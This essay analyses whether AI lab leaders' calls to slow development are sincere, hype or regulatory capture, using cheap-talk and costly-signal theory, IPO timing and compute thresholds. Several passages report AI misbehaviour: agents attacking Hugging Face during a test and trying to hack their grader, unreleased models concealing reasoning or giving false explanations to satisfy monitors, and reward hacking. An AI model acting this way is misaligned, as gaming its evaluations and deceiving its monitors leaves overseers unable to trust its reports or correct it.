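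Real companies can also enforce a deal without a law, because they compete more than once. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that have been competing normally until one says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They could both hold back until one of them cheats, and then go back to competing. With the T = 5 payoffs, a company that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while one that keeps the deal gets 4 each round. Keeping the deal is worthwhile as long as each company values the next round at least a third as much as the current one.

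The threat to start racing again can deter cheating only if the companies can detect each other's cheating and there is a next round that matters. Embedded evaluators could help with detection. The second condition is less certain to hold in AI. If one round of cheating let a lab use its own models to pull permanently ahead, it would be too late for its rival to respond by racing again.

### Leaders and laggards

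So far the two companies have been equals. If one is ahead, a slowdown that preserves their order is worth more to that company, which keeps its lead, than to the one behind, which loses a chance to catch up.

If mutual slowing is worth 5 to the leader and 2.5 to the laggard in the earlier table with T = 3, the leader will slow once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The laggard never will, because it can get 3 by racing while the leader waits. It would still prefer a slowdown that bound both companies to an unrestrained race, since 2.5 is more than 2. If mutual slowing were worth less than 2 to the laggard, it would oppose even an enforceable deal. So it isn't surprising if companies near the front are the keenest on pacing and those further behind see no need for it. Zuckerberg's view that no common slowdown is necessary would fit the second group, though he may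 just think the danger is smaller.

Whether a lab's call for a slowdown can be believed also depends on when the lab makes it. In June the policy writer Dean Ball, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, wrote that labs recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors match it and profit margins shrink. By his account, every week of delay cuts into that window, so holding back a finished model is expensive. Once the model is on sale, though, a halt to everyone's next model would make the window longer. A lab might therefore welcome a slowdown the month after a launch but oppose one the month before, with no change in what it believes about safety.

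A lab that is behind can also want a slowdown if the limit applies only to models stronger than its own, because the leader would then have to wait while the other lab caught up. So two labs can both sincerely want to slow down but want quite different rules.

Talk is a poor way to settle this sort of disagreement. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied firms that might enter a market with room for only one of them. He found that free, non-binding talk let them coordinate partly, but never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. In the later review, he and Rabin add that each side tends to argue for its preferred arrangement, and that arguing can use up much of what they stood to gain. Amodei and Altman could both sincerely want capability thresholds and still spend a year arguing over whether Congress or the labs should write them, while the models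 keep improving.

### When a few would race anyway

So far we have assumed that each company knows the other's payoffs. Real labs have to guess, and fear can do a lot of damage even when almost everyone would rather hold back. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries deciding whether to build new weapons. Each country knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Nearly every country would rather that neither built, but would build if it expected the other to. A few would build regardless.

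Their argument can be applied to labs using made-up numbers, in which a lab loses 10 if it falls behind and gains 1 if it is alone in front. Racing also brings each lab a private loss between 0 and 8, with every value equally likely, which could include its leaders' fear of the technology. One lab in eight loses less than 1 by racing, so it races whatever its rival does. A lab whose loss is slightly above 1 might face one of these labs, so it races as a precaution, and the share of racers rises to 27%. Labs with somewhat larger losses must then allow for that 27%, which raises the share to 42%, then 60%, then 80%, and finally 100%. Every lab races, although seven in eight would have slowed if they had been sure their rival would too.

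A smaller share of committed racers would start the same spiral, but it would take more steps. The spiral stops only if so few labs have a small or moderate amount to lose from racing that the fear can't spread.

Baliga and Sjöström found that if committed racers are rare enough, talk alone can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing. Before choosing, each player sends either a friendly message ("dove") or an aggressive one ("hawk"). Ordinary players say dove and mean it. Committed racers also say dove, hoping to catch the other side off guard. The players in between say hawk, because they most want to match the other side's choice, and after a hawk message both sides know what will follow. If both players say hawk, they both hold back, but if only one does, they both build.

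When two players both say "dove", each knows that the other isn't one of the players who fall between committed racers and ordinary players. The spiral needs those intermediate players to spread fear from the committed racers to everyone else. Ordinary players can therefore trust someone who says "dove", although they will occasionally meet a committed racer who said it too, and lose badly.

Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of sincere and insincere offers. They count Winston Churchill's 1913 proposal that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday" as a sincere dove's offer. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one, with no intention of respecting it, but the British couldn't be sure whether he was sincere.

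In this model, both sincere labs and committed racers would send dove messages like Amodei's and Altman's calls for pacing, so whether to trust one depends on how common you think committed racers are. Tough talk doesn't prove that someone can't be persuaded, either. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. Similarly, Zuckerberg's comments don't establish that Meta would race whatever everyone else did.

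Talk alone can lead to restraint only if most players prefer mutual restraint. Baliga and Sjöström say that talking first is useless when both sides are known to gain by arming whatever the other does, and that a large advantage from moving first makes this situation more likely. Anyone who thinks recursive self-improvement will give the winner a permanent lead should therefore expect less from talk between labs than someone who expects rivals to catch up. Baliga and Sjöström also class an arms treaty with nobody to enforce it as cheap talk. By that standard, the voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White House is cheap talk, as their leaders' speeches are.

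### Paying to be believed

Speakers whose words aren't enough can make a sacrifice instead. In 1973, Michael Spence used education to show when this works. Suppose a good job is worth 2 units of effort to any applicant, and a degree takes an able applicant 1 unit and a less able one 3. Only able applicants will get the degree, so an employer can use it to identify them even if the course taught nothing useful. But if the degree took everyone 1 unit, everyone would get one, and the employer couldn't use it to tell applicants apart.

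A costly signal is an act that an insincere speaker would find too damaging to copy. Delaying a model is therefore a costly signal only if it hurts the lab more than an insincere lab would have been willing to bear.

Political scientists took up the idea to explain how governments make threats and promises believable. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two methods, which Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a promise in public. It sinks costs when it incurs them now, whatever it does afterwards. Slantchev (2004) points out that mobilising an army does both, since the country has to pay for the troops in any case and also improves its chances if war comes. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added installment costs, which a government incurs later whatever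 it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but can partly recover through its later conduct.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The examples in the third column below are theirs, while the last column illustrates what a lab might do to make an offer to slow down believable.

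| Mechanism | When the sender pays | AI examples from CSET | What a lab might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | Promise a delay with a date that outsiders can check |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing and registration, large investments in testing facilities | Keep a finished model off the market for a month |
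| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools to account for chips in data centres | Fund outside evaluators every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some of it recoverable | More interpretable models, work on standards, alternative designs | Pay a deposit that it gets back if it keeps to the slowdown |

A promise constrains a lab only if people can tell when the lab has broken it and care enough to punish it. A breach is easier to identify with Anthropic's 14-day wait than with Amodei's "we would stop". Patell and Guest, who write about the United States reassuring its adversaries, doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the country gained by it. Shareholders might likewise forgive a lab that broke a promise to slow down and then won the market, though staff who had joined because of the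 promise might not.

Sunk and installment costs have a different weakness. Patell and Guest argue that they don't work well when the gain from cheating is enormous, because an aggressive country has even more reason than a restrained one to keep its rivals calm, and will readily accept the same costs. Similarly, a lab that thought it was months from a permanent lead might accept a six-week delay to keep its competitors relaxed. If it was just trying to sell this year's model before somebody matched it, six weeks would be a serious loss. How much a delay proves therefore depends on how large you think the gain is, and the people who worry most about recursive self-improvement should find a delay least convincing.

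Patell and Guest have more hope for reducible costs, which give the sender a concrete reason to behave well later. One version is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the sender forfeits if it breaks its commitment. With the T = 5 payoffs, a lab that would lose a deposit of 2.5 by racing has the same incentive as one facing a fine of 2.5. The labs could set this up without Congress, but they would need someone to hold the money and decide whether a lab had raced. If the winner could take a permanent lead, even the largest deposit a company could afford might be too small.

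Besides a signal's cost, it matters how easily a company can send it without doing what it is supposed to represent. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this "fakeability." Anthropic's 14-day wait is fairly fakeable because the company itself decides which research is exempt.

### The report that angered Altman

Toner, who wrote *Decoding Intentions* with Imbrie and Daniels, was also on OpenAI's board. The report's case study of how companies release language models criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have set off, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. It praised Anthropic for holding Claude back until another company had released something similar. The report classed this as an installment cost, since Anthropic would pay for its caution over time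 and couldn't recover the money. Amodei later made a similar point on a podcast, saying the decision had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, as Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports, though he has an interest in making his company's restraint sound like a sacrifice.

Altman reprimanded Toner over the report. In an email seen by The New York Times, he wrote that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company, according to Futurism. Toner defended it as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to judge the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, also citing The New York Times, reports that Altman tried to remove her from the board in the weeks that followed. A source told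 The New Yorker that he had played board members off against each other in the attempt.

In November 2023 Toner and other directors fired Altman with little explanation. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and he was back in less than five days. Toner resigned. The next year, in an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she accused him of repeated dishonesty.

In his email, Altman behaved as though an unflattering comparison with Anthropic could seriously harm OpenAI. If so, public commitments may constrain a lab more than a cynic would expect, because it wants to protect its reputation. But he might equally have been angry with any director who criticised the company in print during a federal investigation, so the email is weak evidence of how he sees signals.

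The aftermath bears on a problem that Patell and Guest call type shift. Most theories of costly signals assume that the sender's intentions stay the same, but an organisation's intentions can change when it replaces its leaders or when they change their minds. Of the four directors who removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, stayed on the new board. Anyone who had trusted OpenAI's promises because the old board could remove its chief executive now had to decide whether to trust the new board.

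## Testing the hype and reputation readings

If the warnings are advertising, they should cluster around product launches and fundraising, and lab leaders should drop them when no customers or investors are listening. If the warnings are meant to protect reputations, they should follow scandals, resignations or legal trouble, and any promises that come with them should be easy to keep. If leaders mean what they say, they should say much the same in private and grow more worried as evidence of danger grows.

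Many events fit all three descriptions. An observation helps only if it is more likely under one reading than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere leader would speak up after a serious accident 90% of the time, and that a leader thinking only of his reputation would too. We then can't use a speech after an accident to distinguish between them. But suppose there is a 60% chance that a sincere leader voiced the same fear privately years earlier, and only a 10% chance that an advertiser did. Finding such a message should then shift even odds between the two to six to one in favour of sincerity.

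### Before there was much to sell

Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. That year he and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents in which badly designed AI systems do unintended harm. One of the problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess might switch off its camera.

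In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Amodei wrote in September that the agents had also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper he co-wrote, discussed this kind of failure, so he had been worrying about it for ten years, starting when he had no company of his own to promote. The paper was much calmer than his recent essays, though, and said people could discuss accidents usefully without bringing in extreme scenarios about superintelligence. It is good evidence of a long interest in safety, but it doesn't show that he expected a catastrophe in 2016.

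In May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI was founded, Altman told Musk in a private email that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It wasn't meant for customers, which counts against the hype reading. But Musk was already well known for fearing AI, and Altman wanted his help starting a lab, so the email may have been partly a sales pitch.

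Hassabis has long hoped for a CERN-style research centre, which would require his company to share its most valuable work with rivals. His continued support for it is some evidence against the hype reading, but recommending the centre has never required him to give anything up.

Tech Trenches, the programmer's blog that mocked Anthropic's June pledge, traces the advertising back to 2019. That year OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full, and Amodei led the research team that had built it. OpenAI had nothing on sale at the time, but it needed money and so had investors to impress. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Even so, the older record makes it unlikely that these leaders invented their fears for the share sales of 2026.

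### What people inside the labs think

Staff see the same test results as their bosses, and some have spoken up at an awkward time for their employers. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and left the industry after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Expecting suspicion, he added that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt".

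The next day Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said the risk from current models was low, which most headlines left out.

Joe Benton, formerly of one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote on 11 September that he had left "to hold AI companies accountable" and that humanity might not survive the arrival of superintelligence. The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes his post.

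On 24 November, five days after Anthropic listed its shares, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the models concealed their reasoning or gave false explanations that seemed designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted both companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

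Testimony from two dozen sources doesn't show what most staff think. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and worried people are probably keener than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the testimony does make it harder to believe the simplest hype reading, that executives made up the danger to impress customers. The researchers who build the models would be well placed to notice if they had, and some of them found the danger convincing enough to resign.

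Insiders can still be wrong about the danger. Hubinger's 10% is a personal guess about something that has never happened, and other serious researchers put the figure near zero. But his sincerity depends only on whether he believes his estimate.

### Why believers keep building

The same insiders are much less reassuring about whether their employers would slow down. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly, although he told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere and that competition made it hard to protect. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on, but less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that some of Axios' sources feared executives would put profits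 ahead of safety.

Someone can be very frightened of AI and still have a reason to build it. Suppose a chief executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if his own careful company leads and 15% if a careless rival does. He would then expect dropping out to raise the risk by five percentage points. If he later revised his estimates to 20% and 40%, he would expect dropping out to add 20 points, so his greater fear would give him a stronger reason to stay in the race. This reasoning depends on him thinking his company is more careful than its rivals, which most chief executives probably find easy to believe.

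Altman reasoned roughly this way in his email to Musk, where he assumed that someone would build AI and asked who it should be. Amodei considered a slowdown pointless in 2023, seven years after he started working on the risks. In January 2026, while his own company was in the race, he wrote an essay that Quartz summarised as saying the prize was too large for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down.

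In an interview published in September, Altman called it "unacceptable" to run a risk of about 10% that AI kills everyone this decade, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026). Applying that standard to OpenAI would mean he had to stop building if he thought the risk had reached 10%. But he didn't give his own estimate, so he can keep building as long as he believes the risk is lower or that stopping wouldn't reduce it.

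The leaders have worried about AI for about a decade, but it is mostly only recently that they have said publicly that they are willing to slow down. Evidence that they are sincerely worried therefore does little to show that they would accept a slowdown.

### Warnings and the calendar

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case that the warnings are timed for commercial gain. On 1 June, Anthropic filed confidential papers for its flotation, or first public sale of shares, and three days later it published *When AI builds itself*. Amodei's first pacing essay came out on 12 September, ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. His second came out on 30 November, eleven days after the flotation. In January, when an update to Claude appeared on the same day as an Amodei essay, Quartz called the timing "marketing-grade". The programmer behind Tech Trenches concedes that he can't prove anyone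 timed the warnings, but says he doesn't need to.

He does at least need to show that the warnings fall near such events more often than they would by chance. Between 1 September and 30 November, his list contains four launches or financing events:

- 22 September: Anthropic released Opus 5.5.
- 26 October: Anthropic made its prospectus public.
- 9 November: Anthropic released two more models.
- 19 November: Anthropic listed its shares.

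Both essays appeared within eleven days of an event. Of the 91 days in the period, 70 are that close to at least one event, so an essay published on a random day would have a 77% chance of meeting the same standard. Two essays published at random would both meet it 59% of the time. Because a busy company nearly always has something to sell, the timing of these essays is very weak evidence about why Amodei wrote them.

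The gap in June was much shorter, at three days. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb points out that Anthropic must have known about the filing when it published the paper. The paper asked the world to keep the option of stopping the AI development that the filing depended on. But itbb rejects the charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic had paid "a real and continuing price" that spring for one of its safety positions.

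The reputation reading fits the events of September better. Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, Hubinger agreed with him on Wednesday, and by Saturday Amodei had published his essay and the heads of other labs had endorsed it. Bloomberg named Coxon's resignation as one reason fear of AI had entered the mainstream that week. A company whose staff were publicly calling it reckless had an obvious reason to respond.

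Anthropic probably started preparing before Coxon left, and the departure may have affected the date of the essay more than its contents. The essay was nearly 4,000 words long, and the offer to outside evaluators already included desks, access badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", but Amodei didn't call for pacing until seven months later.

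The Hugging Face attack is even harder to use as evidence, because it was both a scandal and a new reason for concern. A sincere leader would have become more worried after it, and a leader who feared investigators or angry voters would have wanted to look worried, so both would have spoken up within a few months.

### The flotation and the share price

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, including about $79.4 billion for the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. Investors including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The shares closed their first day up 17% at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

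If the September essay was meant to raise Anthropic's valuation, it had no obvious success. In early October, prospective investors thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and cut it again when technology shares fell in early November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The estimates might have been lower without the essay, but nobody can observe that.

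The November essay would also have been more useful as advertising before the share sale, but it appeared after Anthropic had raised the money. Anthropic's leaders still had much to gain from a higher share price, though. Amodei and his six co-founders owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 1% rise from that price would add about $1.5 billion to the value of their shares.

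Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the essay, up 15.9% from $91.88 the previous Friday, which added about $190 billion to the company's market value, according to the German stock-market article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Tech Trenches gives a rise of about 7%, which was the morning figure.

Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a training delay, but other news could also help explain the rise. MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that same day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that copy an index have to hold the shares in it, so an addition forces them to buy. There was also speculation about strong November revenue and an Anthropic announcement on encryption. An automated news alert, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT)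 Stock Jumps 15.9%*, classed the revenue estimate and the index purchases as good news for the shares and the training delay as bad news.

The shares were already recovering before anyone had read the essay, having climbed 24% from their 25 November low by the end of that week. Index purchases may not explain all of Monday's rise either. MSCI had announced the addition more than a week earlier, which gave traders time to buy ahead of the funds, and shares don't always rise when they join an index. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). With four possible causes and one day of trading, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

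The same caution applies to falls in the share price. Anthropic's shares first dropped below the offer price on 24 November, the day of the Axios report. Zoller (2026) notes in *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* that technology shares fell widely that day, so the drop doesn't prove that frightening news drives investors away.

Even if the essay had caused the whole rise on 30 November, that would only show that investors liked it, since people can profit from saying things they believe. The rise does suggest that shareholders didn't regard a six-week delay as a serious loss, which makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice.

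### OpenAI's postponed flotation

Altman took the opposite course, at least in public. On 11 September, the day before Amodei's first essay, he told Fortune that the safety situation made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". He ruled out an IPO in 2026 and said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

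Altman cited the alarm as a reason to wait before selling shares, which fits poorly with the hype reading. If warnings of catastrophe helped to sell shares, a week when the whole country was talking about them would have been a good time to sell.

Altman may have given a safety reason for a decision that OpenAI had nearly made on financial grounds. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a flotation in June, but that same month The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards 2027. The main concern then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its own flotation and quickly tumbled. Markets were still unsettled in September.

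OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public but kept seeking money from private investors. In October it was hurrying to secure their commitments before Anthropic listed, according to The Paypers, which cites two people who spoke to Reuters. It told investors that growth had accelerated since the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model. The postponement is therefore little evidence of how much income Altman would give up for safety.

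### Whether fear sells

Some analysts think Anthropic had to speak up because safety is part of what it sells. "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for," Carolina Milanesi of the research firm Creative Strategies told TheWrap after the September essay, which she thought reinforced that credibility. TheWrap added that talk of a slowdown could lower Wall Street's expectations of how fast Anthropic should move, which would help a company that spends heavily on each new model. TheWrap still thought Amodei's concern was real.

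Amodei has made a version of the commercial argument himself. He told Fortune that safety has helped Anthropic's sales because businesses want models they can control and understand, as Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) recounts. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

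These arguments support the reputation reading more than the hype reading. A bank choosing a chatbot may well pay extra for a supplier that seems careful, but it has no obvious reason to pay extra because the supplier's products might kill everyone. The two messages can reinforce each other, since a careful supplier benefits if customers think AI is dangerous. But a bank that is too afraid of AI might not buy a chatbot at all.

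Warnings can also put off investors. State of AI argued in September that no bank organising a $2 trillion flotation would want its client's head of alignment science to announce that there was no plan. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor". SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* points out that the pressure can grow after a flotation, because analysts may decide that a cautious company is too slow if a rival releases something better.

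This reply works well against the idea that Anthropic staged the resignation and Hubinger's comments, but it is less convincing for Amodei's essay, in which he presented a plan and told readers that the right company was in charge of it. Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, whereas Amodei said it would let inspectors in, which an investor might find comforting.

Anthropic also faces political risk for its public positions on safety and regulation. It told investors that these positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, lost government contracts and visa problems for its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its tools in some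 offensive operations. That dispute was about military use, so it doesn't show that Washington punishes calls for a slowdown. But when reporters asked Trump in September about Amodei's concerns, he blamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen". A company that cared only about pleasing the government would probably have kept quiet.

### What Anthropic told its investors

If warnings about AI's dangers help sell shares, as the hype reading holds, we would expect many of them in the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October, because a prospectus is written to sell shares.

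Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to list risks, and wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. SpaceX used 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But companies have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, because shareholders can sue over a danger they weren't told about. Many of Anthropic's 93 pages cover ordinary troubles such as chip shortages, insurance and the loss of key staff.

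The S-1's wording was milder than its page count suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem. He thought it played down the danger "quite a lot", as well as its willingness to pay for safety. According to Newsbeast, Anthropic attributed the gravest warning to researchers and policymakers, whereas Hubinger had written that "we" believe it. State of AI had predicted in September that the lawyers would recast extinction as reputational harm and liability, and they mostly did.

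Anthropic warned investors about catastrophe less strongly than Amodei warned the public, which is hard to reconcile with the hype reading. The reputation reading can easily explain the difference, because a company protecting its standing would tell each audience what it wanted to hear. Sincerity can also explain it, if cautious lawyers edited what a sincere company told investors.

Zvi also found that Anthropic's central business plan was to have AI build its successors, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Five weeks later Amodei asked Congress for a law to slow that process. He could sincerely want both, just as a company in a prisoner's dilemma might keep racing while asking for a penalty on racing. But investors who read the prospectus had no reason to expect Anthropic to give up the race without such a law.

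## Testing the moat reading

The law Amodei wants would slow Anthropic down too. On the moat reading, Anthropic would gladly accept that because the law would do more damage to start-ups and to rivals that give their models away. Testing this requires looking at which companies each rule would cover and how much it would burden them.

### How a rule can protect the companies it binds

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and shape it to suit themselves, an idea now called regulatory capture. Trucking firms lobby over trucking rules because their profits depend on them, while voters have little reason to study them. Stigler thought established firms especially valued rules that kept newcomers out or held back substitutes, as when butter producers wanted to suppress margarine. For a lab that charges for access to its models, the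 substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman added in 1983 that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. If the rivals then charge more or produce less, the company can sell more or raise its own prices, even if no rival goes bankrupt. So the fact that Anthropic would also have to obey the law isn't a complete defence.

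The same year, Bruce Yandle described alliances between "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists insincere, or the moral argument wrong. Lab leaders are harder to judge than either group because the same person can believe a slowdown is right and also profit from it.

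### What a threshold changes

Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $20 million a year in tests, audits and staff. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half.

Three such start-ups close, and the lab picks up $100 million of their $120 million in sales. If 40 cents of each extra dollar is profit, the lab gains $40 million, twice what the law costs it. This is a simple example of Salop and Scheffman's argument.

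Now suppose the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The start-ups survive, the lab gains no customers, and it still pays its $20 million. On these numbers, a lab that cared only about money would rather have no law.

Lawmakers can also base the threshold on computing power, measured in the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Such a threshold can catch small companies by accident. Many start-ups fine-tune someone else's open-weight model, training it a little further for a particular job. If the law counts the original training, a start-up with very few computers of its own could exceed the threshold.

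The table shows compliance costs as a share of revenue, assuming that the two larger companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Who has to comply | Lab with $10 billion | Challenger with $600 million | Start-up with $40 million, fine-tuning a 10²⁵ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.2% | 3.3% | 50% |
| Companies with revenue above $500 million | 0.2% | 3.3% | Exempt |
| Anyone using a model of 10²⁵ operations or more | 0.2% | 3.3% | 50%, if the original training counts |
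| Anyone using a model of 10²⁶ operations or more | 0.2% | 3.3% | Exempt |
| Companies above both $500 million and 10²⁵ operations | 0.2% | 3.3% | Exempt |

None of these thresholds helps the challenger, whose burden as a share of revenue is about 17 times the lab's. The challenger can afford to pay, but the law still puts it at a disadvantage. Thresholds therefore protect small companies much better than they protect a medium-sized company trying to reach the frontier.

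### The charge against Anthropic

Amodei wrote in the November essay that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". David Sacks replied that Anthropic's own sample legislation set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ operations, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column. The strongest models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and even California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

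Sacks said the low threshold had the "practical effect of sweeping in as many smaller models and companies as possible". He said a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model above the threshold "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". Both remarks appear in English in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean article that shares his suspicion. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as writing, "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious."

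In August Sacks had also attacked the idea of testing models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted a queue for approval. Waiting would probably hurt a start-up with one product more than a lab that can keep selling last year's model.

Others have made the charge on behalf of start-ups and open models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that designing rules around labs with large legal teams lets those labs write the rules and "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. An unsigned web page, *What's Happening Now*, attributes a blunter version to Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics: "The key threat to the profitability of frontier models is open weights." He reportedly argued that if the labs frighten everyone, governments will naturally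 forbid open models and allow only "trusted developers".

Critics also suspect that people close to Anthropic would do the inspecting. In a September post printed in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR claims to take no money from AI companies but gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that charity, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Lawmakers could address this concern by having the government pick the evaluators, and Amodei's outline allows for government evaluators.

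The American Conservative also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. If so, that is $200 million a year, or 2% of the large lab's revenue in the table and five times the start-up's. A law that required every developer to spend on this scale would shut small developers out.

Sacks has a good case if the compute threshold is the bill's only test, but his "presumably" shows that he was inferring the effect on start-ups. Anthropic based the draft bill on a framework it published in June, which had a second test. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the framework covers developers only if they build very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the bill keeps that test, a start-up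 that fine-tunes an open model is exempt wherever the compute threshold is set.

Safety is also a reason to set a low compute threshold, because training methods improve, and training with 10²⁵ operations will produce a more capable model in a few years than it does now. But this is a stronger reason for monitoring smaller models than for giving a small company the same paperwork as OpenAI.

### The five principles, one at a time

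Amodei's November outline applies to frontier models and the companies that build them. Whether it exempts small developers therefore depends mostly on how Congress defines "frontier", and the answer is the same for all five principles. The principles differ more in which frontier companies they would burden most.

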